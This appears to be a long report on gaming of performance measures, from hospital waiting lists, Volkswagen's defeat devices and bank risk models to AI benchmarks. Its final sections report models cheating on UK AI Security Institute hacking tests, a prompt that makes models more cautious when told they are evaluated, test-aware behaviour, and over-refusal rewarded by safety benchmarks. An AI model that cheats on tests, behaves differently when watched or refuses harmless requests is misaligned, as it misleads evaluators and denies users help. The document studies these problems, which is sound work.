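Official waiting times may also have left out part of patients' actual waits, because patients joined the inpatient list only when a specialist decided to admit them. A study by Marques and colleagues, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014), found that official waits fell sharply between 2006 and 2009 but total waits in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer having tests and assessments before they joined the list. The study covered joint replacements in the years after the star ratings, so it does not overturn the earlier findings. It does raise the possibility that some hospitals moved waiting to the period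 before the official count began.

### Patients missing from the list

Waiting times were also misreported at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, where a scandal broke in 2014. The US Department of Veterans Affairs wanted its hospitals to see patients within 14 days, and waiting times counted in managers' performance reviews. The department's inspector general found that a sample of 226 veterans had waited an average of 115 days for a first appointment with a primary care doctor, while the hospital's figures gave an average of 24. A further 1,700 veterans were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official list. The head of the department, Eric Shinseki, resigned.

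The dispute in England in 2025 and 2026 is about "validation", in which hospital staff go through the waiting list and remove people who have died, recovered, had treatment elsewhere or appear twice. The NHS paid hospitals to do more of it, and critics objected that ministers were presenting a shorter list as progress when part of the fall came from removals. Validation is legitimate in itself because it makes the list more accurate, and a removal is gaming only if the patient still needs treatment. It is impossible to tell from the list's total whether such patients were removed, but an independent body could contact a random sample of the people removed and ask whether they still need treatment.

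## Car emissions tests and banks' own risk estimates

Car makers and banks resemble AI developers more closely than schools, police forces or hospitals do, because they compete for customers while answering to a regulator. A car maker that cheats on an emissions test may be able to sell a cheaper or more powerful car than an honest rival, and a bank that understates its risks can lend more. These firms also supply much of the evidence that regulators use to judge them.

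### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

US regulators allow the sale of a new car model only if it passes a laboratory emissions test. A driver runs the car on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill, following a published sequence of speeds and accelerations called a drive cycle. Every car follows the same cycle, so the results are comparable. Engineers therefore also know exactly what the car will do during the test, and ordinary traffic almost never repeats that pattern.

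In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would want to buy. They therefore wrote software to recognise the published drive cycles used in emissions tests. The software ran the car's emission controls fully during a test and cut them back at other times, when the car emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* calls this a defeat device, a term for anything that bypasses or disables a required part of the emission controls. Writers on AI safety often cite the case as a warning about models that behave differently when tested.

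Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars, and the engineers suspected that running in test mode was straining them. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test. They also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't need to steer during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars it had already sold, and told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

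### Three cars on Californian roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, paid West Virginia University to test European diesel cars on American roads. The university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), puts the award at about $69,000. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on highways, in cities and in the hills. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The study did not name the cars, but the centre named them in later slides.

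| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the hills | Not tested |

Cold engines could not explain the difference, because the laboratory test included a cold start, which usually raises emissions, whereas the team began its road tests with warm engines. None of the cars showed a fault code. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, but the tests did show that something was wrong with two of them. The BMW's results suggest that a diesel car could come close to meeting the limits without cheating, at least if it was large and expensive.

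The regulators asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For over 18 months its employees answered with data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating only in September 2015.

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars in the United States. Earlier US settlements had totaled more than $15 billion. The company has estimated the total cost of the scandal at more than €30 billion (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*).

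The criminal cases are still going on. In 2017 US courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison, one for 40 months and the other for seven years. In June 2023 a German court gave Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, a suspended sentence and a €1.1 million fine, according to Mexico Business News' *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. It sentenced Jens Hadler, the former head of diesel development, to four and a half years in prison and the engineer Hanno Jelden to two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The other two received suspended sentences.

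Those verdicts are under appeal. On 24 November 2026 the same court opened its last major trial over the affair, against six former executives and employees, with hearings scheduled until December 2028 (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*). Prosecutors accuse them of failing to stop the production and sale of cars they knew had a defeat device. The former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, denies responsibility, and as of May 2025 it was unclear whether his trial would resume.

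Volkswagen was probably not the only car maker to use a prohibited device. ICCT researchers later reviewed tests of European diesel cars built before 2017 and found suspicious levels of nitrogen oxides in at least 77 per cent of tests and vehicle averages. They consider a prohibited device likely in these cases, but they inferred this from the emissions, and a court may require more evidence. In July 2026 a British court ruled largely in favour of several car makers in a case about diesel emissions, according to n-tv's *Britische Justiz entscheidet größtenteils zugunsten der Autobauern* (2026).

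In 2017 the European Union added a road test for nitrogen oxides, using portable equipment like West Virginia University's. The route and traffic vary, so software has no fixed pattern to detect. Newer diesel cars emit far less on the road than older models did.

### Taped seams and thin-air fuel savings

Car makers also gamed Europe's fuel consumption test, mostly without breaking the law. The official figure came from a laboratory cycle that the industry had known for years, run at test facilities that the car makers paid. The rules did not expressly forbid modifying the test car, and companies removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over the seams in the bodywork, and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune the engine to do well at the exact speeds in the cycle.

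Before 2007, no binding European rule depended on the test result. The EU then announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each company's new cars, which regulators calculate from fuel consumption. Companies that left their cars unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also began to tax cars based on their official emissions.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official figures with fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers of Dutch company cars. They defined the gap as

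gap = (fuel used on the road − official fuel use) / official fuel use

A car that officially uses 4 litres per 100 kilometres but actually uses 6 has a gap of 50 per cent. The table shows how much the gap had grown, in percentage points, compared with models released in 1998 or earlier. The figures account for changes in the mix of models, distance driven and time of year.

| Year of release | Growth of gap since 1998 | Stage of the EU limit |
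|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2.6 | |
| 2006 | 3.8 | |
| 2007 | 8.5 | Announced |
| 2008 | 8.9 | |
| 2009 | 13.7 | Passed into law |
| 2010 | 17.9 | |
| 2011 | 18.3 | |
| 2012 | 28.6 | First enforced |
| 2013 | 35.9 | |
| 2014 | 40.7 | |

The gap was already about 12 per cent for the oldest models, and by 2014 it exceeded 50 per cent. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the official improvement since the policy began was false. The real share, about a third, is similar to the better results for American school tests.

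Drivers whose employers pay for fuel may drive wastefully, but this would not make the gap grow unless they became more wasteful every year. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025), which uses newer data from the same fuel cards, considers the data a good representation of the country's cars. ICCT researchers found a similar trend among German drivers who recorded their own fuel use, where the gap grew from 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 to about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016.

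### Who gained

In 2017 the ICCT estimated that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption cost a car buyer about €400 a year in extra fuel, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*. An accurate label would not have made the same car burn less, so it would have helped buyers only by leading them to choose a different car or pay a lower price.

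Reynaert and Sallee argue that buyers benefited overall from the gaming of emissions tests. Without a limit on emissions, gaming harms buyers because they pay more for efficiency that does not exist. Under a strict limit, gaming lets car makers avoid the cost of complying honestly, and some of that saving reaches buyers through lower prices. In simulations of the European market, the benefit from lower prices was about ten times the harm from choosing the wrong car, even when buyers believed the false figures.

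This result depends on a model of how companies set prices, and it excludes climate damage. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that the missing reductions in carbon dioxide caused $1.2 billion of damage a year between 2010 and 2014. If they are right about prices, the buyers of a gamed product may have little reason to complain, and the harm falls on people outside the sale.

### The gap under the new test

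In 2017 the EU began replacing the old laboratory cycle with a more realistic one. The gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions fell sharply, then grew from about 8 per cent in 2018 to 14.1 per cent for cars registered in 2022 (ICCT, 2024).

According to the European Environment Agency, official consumption figures still come from laboratory tests, but since 2021 new cars have had to carry meters that record the fuel they use on the road. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, analysed readings from about 8 million cars. Cars without a plug emitted 18 per cent more CO2 than their official figures in 2021 and 19 per cent more in 2023. For plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or on fuel, the gap grew from 265 to 401 per cent, so in 2023 they emitted about five times the official amount.

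Most of the gap for plug-in hybrids arises because the official calculation assumes that people drive on the battery much more than they do. A car maker that sells more plug-in hybrids improves its official average without tampering with anything, even if the owners never charge the cars.

Between 2018 and 2023, official average emissions from new cars fell by 28 per cent, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent. Nearly all of the real reduction came from the growing number of fully electric cars. For other cars, official emissions fell by 16 per cent and real emissions by 1 per cent.

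The EU plans to correct its assumption about plug-in hybrids in 2027, and is considering whether, from 2030, to adjust each company's official results using meter readings from its cars. If fines depend on these readings, car makers will have a reason to influence them, and they collect many of the readings themselves. Even so, gaming the lifetime fuel use of millions of cars should be harder than gaming a short test of one.

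### How banks came to measure their own risk

A bank's capital is roughly the owners' money in the business, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators require a minimum, but banks generally want to hold less than regulators would like, because a bank that needs less capital for each loan can make more loans.

Under Basel I, the first international standard for bank capital, a bank had to hold the same capital against a loan to a sound company as against a loan to a risky one, which penalised safe lending. Basel II, the second standard, let banks with approved models estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and based the required capital on that estimate. These banks thus scored themselves using their own data, as AI developers do when they test their models on private data.

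The estimate greatly affects how much capital a bank must hold. Suppose a bank lends companies €1 billion for two and a half years and would lose 45 per cent of any loan that defaulted. The Basel II formula requires about €74 million of capital if the bank estimates the yearly chance of default at 1 per cent, but only about €56 million if it estimates 0.5 per cent. With the lower estimate, €74 million would support about €1.3 billion of loans.

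*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses the German central bank's records of individual loans to study the effects of Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007. Supervisors had to approve the banks' models, and banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. The same bank therefore had some loans for which its own risk estimate determined how much capital it had to hold, and others for which the estimate did not yet affect that amount. Both groups of loans went through the financial crisis, so a general rise in defaults cannot explain a difference between them.

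In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the default rates banks estimated for regulators were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans under the new system had lower reported risk than other loans but defaulted more often. Banks that stood to gain more from under-reporting risk did more of it, which is hard to explain by honest error.

### What the interest rate revealed

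A wrong estimate might only mean that the model was bad, so Behn and colleagues used the interest banks charged to infer what the banks believed. A lender has to charge enough interest to cover its expected losses. If it loses 45 per cent of a defaulted loan, a 1 per cent chance of default adds about 0.45 percentage points to the interest it needs, and a 0.5 per cent chance adds about 0.23. A bank that believed the chance was 0.5 per cent could charge less and win the customer from a rival.

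The banks charged higher interest on loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' own models, although they had reported these loans as less risky. The interest rate is a second measure of risk because a bank loses money if it sets the rate wrong. A rate that is too low doesn't cover defaults, and one that is too high drives borrowers away. The banks faced no such penalty for giving the regulator a wrong estimate, at least in the short run.

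This does not prove that anyone lied. Loan officers set interest rates, while other staff build the regulatory models, and each group may have trusted its own figures. Weak competition for some borrowers could also have raised their interest rates. But those loans did default more often, so the interest rates were a better guide to risk than the official estimates.

### Trading losses beyond the limit

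Banks also use models to estimate the risk of the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. The main figure was value at risk, often defined as the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Houben (2018), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)*, explains that regulators rely on such figures because banking is too complex for them to do the analysis themselves. Banks choose many of the inputs, including which years of past prices to use, and using a calm period produces a lower estimate of risk.

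Unlike the chance of a default, this estimate can be checked every trading day. If a bank reports a limit of $100 million and the limit is accurate, the bank should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Regulators set required capital at 3 times the reported figure, and raised the multiplier in steps to as much as 4 if losses exceeded the figure too often. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a bank that reports a lower figure needs less capital now but risks a penalty later.

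The table gives a simplified example for a bank whose true limit is $100 million. It assumes that trading results follow a bell curve and that the bank starts with a clean record.

| Reported limit ($m) | Days a year with larger losses | Capital at first ($m) | Capital after a year ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 or 3 | 300 | 300 |
| 80 | About 8 | 240 | 300 |
| 50 | About 31 | 150 | 200 |

A bank that understates its risk by a fifth holds $60 million less capital for a while, and then as much as a bank that reports its risk honestly. A bank that halves its estimate still holds less than the honest bank after the full penalty, so the multiplier cannot deter it. Only rejection of the model can, and 31 large losses should certainly prompt a supervisor to reject it.

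Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported limit much more often in the next quarter. In a first draft, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in capital was followed by three times as many breaches. Market turmoil could cause both the fall in capital and the breaches, so they also examined how banks behaved around a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. The results supported the view that banks were trying to save capital by under-reporting risk.

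Under-reporting was especially common when the whole financial system was under strain. *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), the World Economic Forum's summary of the study, concludes that the banks' figures were least informative when accuracy mattered most. Weak banks, like Chicago's low-scoring schools, had the most reason to game their metrics.

### A floor under the models

In 2017 the committee that sets the Basel standards agreed on a floor for the risk-weighted assets that banks calculate with their own models. Capital rules apply to a bank's assets weighted by risk. Under the floor, the total from a bank's own models cannot count as less than 72.5 per cent of the total under the regulators' standard weights. If the standard total is €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank has to hold capital against risk-weighted assets of €72.5 billion.

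The committee also set minimum estimates for the chance of default and stopped banks from using their own models for some assets. For trading, it replaced value at risk with a measure that accounts for the size of the worst losses.

The floor reduces the gain from gaming but doesn't remove it, since a bank that would honestly report €90 billion can still report €75 billion. It also brings back part of the problem with Basel I. A bank whose loans are safe enough to justify a figure of €50 billion gets no credit for the €22.5 billion between that figure and the floor, so the rules give it less reason to avoid riskier loans with the same standard weight.

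Governments have been slow to adopt these rules. The EU began to phase in the floor in 2025, and US agencies proposed another set of changes to their capital rules in March 2026, according to a Columbia Law School blog.

### Honest firms among gaming rivals

Competition makes gaming more profitable. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, an emissions limit roughly tripled a car maker's gain from gaming when it was the only one doing so. The honest companies have to push buyers towards smaller, more efficient cars, while the company that games can sell the cars people prefer. The hypothetical profits below show why other companies might then start gaming too.

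| | Rival is honest | Rival games |
|---|---|---|
| Company is honest | 100 | 80 |
| Company games | 130 | 105 |

The company earns more by gaming, whatever its rival does. The two companies also earn slightly more if both game than if both are honest, because each avoids part of the cost of complying with the rule. An industry in this position has little reason to police itself, and it was a non-profit organisation and a university that exposed Volkswagen.

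The gap grew by a large amount for all ten of the best-represented car brands in Reynaert and Sallee's data, and the differences between models did not increase as the average gap rose. One would expect this if gaming became normal across the industry, but it does not show that companies copied one another, since they all faced the same new rule at about the same time.

The German banks provide more direct evidence that honest or smaller firms can lose out. Behn and colleagues found that the large banks that adopted their own models needed less capital and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted them. The large banks would have had some of this advantage even with honest models, because only they could easily afford to build them.

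Firms also know things that regulators cannot easily find out. Volkswagen's employees knew the cause of the high emissions throughout the 18 months in which regulators were asking about it. Anyone could obtain one of the cars and measure its exhaust, but a bank's outside critics cannot inspect its loans. Even a supervisor who can inspect them may learn little from one bank. If a bank reports a default rate of 0.5 per cent on 200 loans and the true rate is 1 per cent, it will average two defaults a year instead of one, which could easily be bad luck. Behn and colleagues could detect the pattern because German banks had to report individual loans to the central bank, which therefore held the records of many banks.

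## AI benchmarks and leaderboards

AI developers advertise their models with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so anyone can compare two models by giving both the same test. Many benchmarks are public, so a developer can study the questions while the model is still in training. This is the opposite of the weakness in banks' risk estimates, which supervisors struggled to check because the banks held the evidence.

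Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination, a model may reproduce answers it has already seen. Contamination makes the score a poor guide to how the model will handle new questions, and it can happen by accident because people copy and discuss public benchmarks online.

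A developer can also keep every test question out of the training data but train the model on thousands of similar ones. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing contaminated questions does not prevent this. If the test consists of multiple-choice biology questions in English, the model will really get better at answering such questions. Whether that is gaming depends on what people take the score to mean, as it did when American schools coached pupils for one test's style of question.

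### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena looks well protected against contamination, because its questions change every day. Visitors to the site, which an organisation called LMArena runs, type whatever they like, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into scores. Ignoring ties, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

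where A and B are the models' scores. A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64 per cent of its contests, and one with a lead of 10 points just over 51 per cent.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of 2 million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies had tested several anonymous versions of a model on the site and could then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google tested 10. The researchers found no such versions from academic laboratories.

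A score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so a company that picks the highest of many scores tends to pick a lucky one. If 27 versions of a model are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. The company would gain about 20 points without having a better model if the standard deviation is 10 points, and about 100 if it is 50.

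Most of the dispute over the size of the advantage is about this spread. Singh and colleagues' paper reports the gain in their simulation as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures can't both be right under the same assumptions, since more versions should produce a larger gain. Their experiment on the real leaderboard is more informative. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a second model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

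LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena calculates that a company that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new visitors vote. It also points out that the two identical copies scored within each other's margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that keeps the higher score gains from differences within the margin of error.

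LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and it had helped Cohere, a smaller AI company, test nine unreleased models in 2025. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since eight of the study's 13 researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

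LMArena's figure for the effect of luck seems more plausible than 100 points, though even 11 points could change the order of closely ranked models. But new votes correct only for luck, so if one of 27 versions wins because visitors enjoy its manner, it will keep winning. LMArena considers this a benefit because the leaderboard has then helped the developer find its best model. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison objected that this encourages companies to game the leaderboard, and that the unpublished scores would have shown everyone else how good the companies' models usually are.

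Companies on the leaderboard also learn what its visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. To test how much such data helps, they trained versions of a model on the same amount of material but varied the share from Chatbot Arena. As this share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test drawn from Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its results on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the live leaderboard might not show the same gain. The experiment is still a good demonstration of training for one kind of test, although it doesn't show that Google or OpenAI used their data in this way.

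LMArena promised some changes. If a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model at once, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three versions at a time and publication of every score.

### The version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417, which put the model in second place. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta said in the fine print it had submitted an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality". The public could not download that version. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

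LMArena then tested the version that Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on 12 April (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). Formatting probably explains only part of the gap between the two versions, because the submitted version fell only from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted scores for the length and formatting of answers.

The released model was still fairly good. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI tracked at the time, based on an index of results on many benchmarks. This is only a rough second measure, because doing well on mathematics and reasoning tests is different from pleasing visitors to a website. Independent testers can also misjudge a model for mundane reasons, such as the format of its answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, at first gave Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model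 released alongside Maverick, 36 points on its index. It raised the score to 43 after it began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A".

Meta did not break any explicit rule by submitting a special version. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" what it had submitted, and tightened its own policy. Meta said it experiments with "all types of custom variants", and denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

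In an interview reported in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that Meta's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun is a weak source on the details, because he had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). But Meta's own fine print shows that it advertised a score earned by one model and released another, much as European car makers took the side mirrors off the cars they sent for fuel tests.

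### Safety scores that follow general ability

All of this evidence concerns scores for how capable or likeable a model is. The main studies of safety benchmarks have found weaknesses in the tests that a developer could exploit, but they did not investigate whether any developer has done so. The evidence of gaming is therefore much weaker for safety scores than for capability scores.

One weakness is that a safety score may rise when a model simply becomes more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worked out a way to check for this:

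1. Collect the scores of a group of models on tests of knowledge and reasoning. For chat models, they used 26 models and 12 tests.
2. Put the tests on a common scale and find the weighted combination of them on which the models differ most. This becomes each model's capability score. It captured 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models.
3. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety benchmark, and calculate how well the rankings agree.

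The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. When no models are tied, it is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two have swapped places and so have the bottom two. Each of these four models has moved by one place, so the sum of d² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

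The table shows results for two benchmarks that developers have used to measure "alignment", meaning how well a model does what people want. MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations that a language model scores. The last column repeats the calculation with the amount of computation used to train each model.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
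| MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.621 | 0.615 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. MT-Bench therefore looks much like another capability test. A developer could train a larger model, see its alignment score rise, and announce progress on safety without having worked on it. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They also found that many other safety benchmarks correlate highly with capabilities, and say it is hard to predict which ones will without measuring them.

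A benchmark score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate, because a more capable model may really cause fewer accidents, even if its developer deserves no special credit for the improvement. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one. The method is most useful for checking whether a model is safer than others of similar ability. Researchers in Texas did something similar when they subtracted the national improvement from the state's gains.

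### Risks that the benchmarks miss

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them (81 per cent) test only for risks their designers already knew about, for instance with a fixed list of prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Only two looked for unforeseen problems, and only 72 state which risks they leave out.

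Most of the benchmarks also treat every failure alike. In 166 of them, or 79 per cent, the main result is a simple pass or fail rate. Another 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, but only 14 of those give a principled reason for their method. Yu and colleagues say that fixed measures like these invite the kind of gaming that Goodhart and Campbell described, although the review covers how the tests are designed, not how developers behave.

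They propose adjusting refusal rates for how often people really make each kind of request:

adjusted rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an old model from the AI company Anthropic, combined with a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below applies their formula. (For the last two categories the paper prints different results, which do not follow from it.)

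| Category | Test requests refused | Real requests per 100,000 | Not refused per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

Suppose a developer is judged by the unweighted average of the four refusal rates. Refusing the last 2.2 per cent of self-harm requests would raise that average as much as refusing another 2.2 per cent of requests for sexual content. By this formula, which assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests, the first change would stop about one answer in every 100,000 requests and the second about 130. One answer about self-harm may do more damage than many about sex, so frequency alone can't show which change matters more. The unweighted average can't show this either, and a developer who wants a better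 score will make whichever change is easiest.

### Scoring well by refusing

Refusal is the easiest safety behaviour to test, and it dominates the best-known benchmarks. HELM Safety, a leaderboard that began at Stanford University, includes four sets of questions that test it. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) checked whether these sets still distinguish between models. On three of them the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 per cent, so most models passed most of the questions.

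The fourth set, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67 per cent, but it seems to measure several things at once. Stewart and colleagues hid some of the results and predicted them clearly better with three numbers for each model than with one. The three numbers covered direct requests, harmful requests inside a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. The prediction error was 0.258 with three numbers and 0.322 with the best one-number method. If HarmBench measured a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, one number should have been enough to predict which questions each model would pass.

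One hundred of HarmBench's 400 questions are about copyright. A developer could in principle raise a model's score by up to 25 percentage points by training it not to recite song lyrics and books, without making it any less likely to help somebody make a weapon.

A model can also improve its score by refusing too much. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, because it resembles a harmful one. Two researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and two independent researchers tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks for *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They believe it is the largest study to analyse AI safety benchmarks with the statistical methods used for tests of people. Five of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only one, OR-Bench-Hard,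 rewards answering harmless requests that look suspicious.

Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, another refusal test, with a correlation of 0.89. Both benchmarks correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77, so the models that were best at refusing harmful requests were often the worst at answering harmless ones. A plain average of the eight scores would reward this pattern. If a developer made a model more likely to refuse requests, it might gain 8 points on each of the five refusal benchmarks and lose 30 on OR-Bench-Hard. With the other two scores unchanged, its average would rise by 1.25 points, even though it would refuse many more harmless requests.

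Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also showed how little effort this can take. In one experiment they told models, in a hidden instruction, that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. To measure the effect they used a standard formula from educational testing:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability (in this case, its tendency to refuse), b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When the instruction applied to every question, θ typically rose by 1.69. When a is 1, that raises a 50 per cent chance of passing to 84 per cent. The model had not changed, and a developer could remove the instruction as soon as the test ended. The experiment shows that the trick works, but it is not evidence that any developer has used it.

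The same formula helps to detect it. A model that passes hard questions and fails easy ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, one of the signs that exposed cheating teachers in Chicago. This check caught at least 90 per cent of the runs in which a model was extra cautious only on its weakest topic or only after a trigger phrase, but just 35 per cent of those in which it was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like one that is strict. Comparing the model with its earlier results brought detection to between 94 and 97 per cent for every kind of run. The check on answer patterns would also wrongly flag about one ordinary model in ten, and both checks may fail on a model trained to evade them.

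Models sometimes cheat on tests without anyone asking them to. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had to hack into simulated computer systems to find hidden strings of text. The institute counted any shortcut outside the task or against its rules as cheating (The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of its 475 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, because the automated monitor used to detect cheating may have missed some. Cheating on ability tests like these can make a model look more capable than it is. A model might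 also recognise a safety test and behave better during it, but these rates don't measure how often that happens.

### Tests that developers cannot predict

A fixed test gives a developer no reason to work on tasks that the test leaves out. Truong and colleagues analyse this as a game between an evaluator, who wants models to do well on every task that matters to society, and a developer, who wants a high score. The evaluator announces how it will choose the test tasks, the developer decides what kind of model to train, and then the evaluator runs the test and publishes the score. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter, and the developer may know of others, for example from its private safety tests.

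Suppose the evaluator publishes its list of tasks, and one equally important task is missing from it. The developer can train either of two models:

| Model | Score on listed tasks | Score on missing task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 |
| B | 85 | 80 |

Model B is better for society, but the developer will choose model A because it gets the higher published score. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list can rule this out as long as something might be missing from it.

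Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list secret and draws one task from it at random. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the missing task will be drawn, it expects 55 points from model A and 82.5 from model B, so it trains model B. This works even if the evaluator has never thought of the missing task, because the developer's choice depends only on what it believes. In general, the loss to society is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks' real importance, where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and when it is 0, because the beliefs match the real importance, society loses nothing.

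The trouble is that each test reveals something about the next one. Suppose the evaluator shows k tasks in each round and there are F tasks in all. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer knows all the tasks and starts with accurate beliefs about their importance, but gradually learns which ones the evaluator tends to use. After t rounds the loss is then at most

4B × kt / (kt + F)

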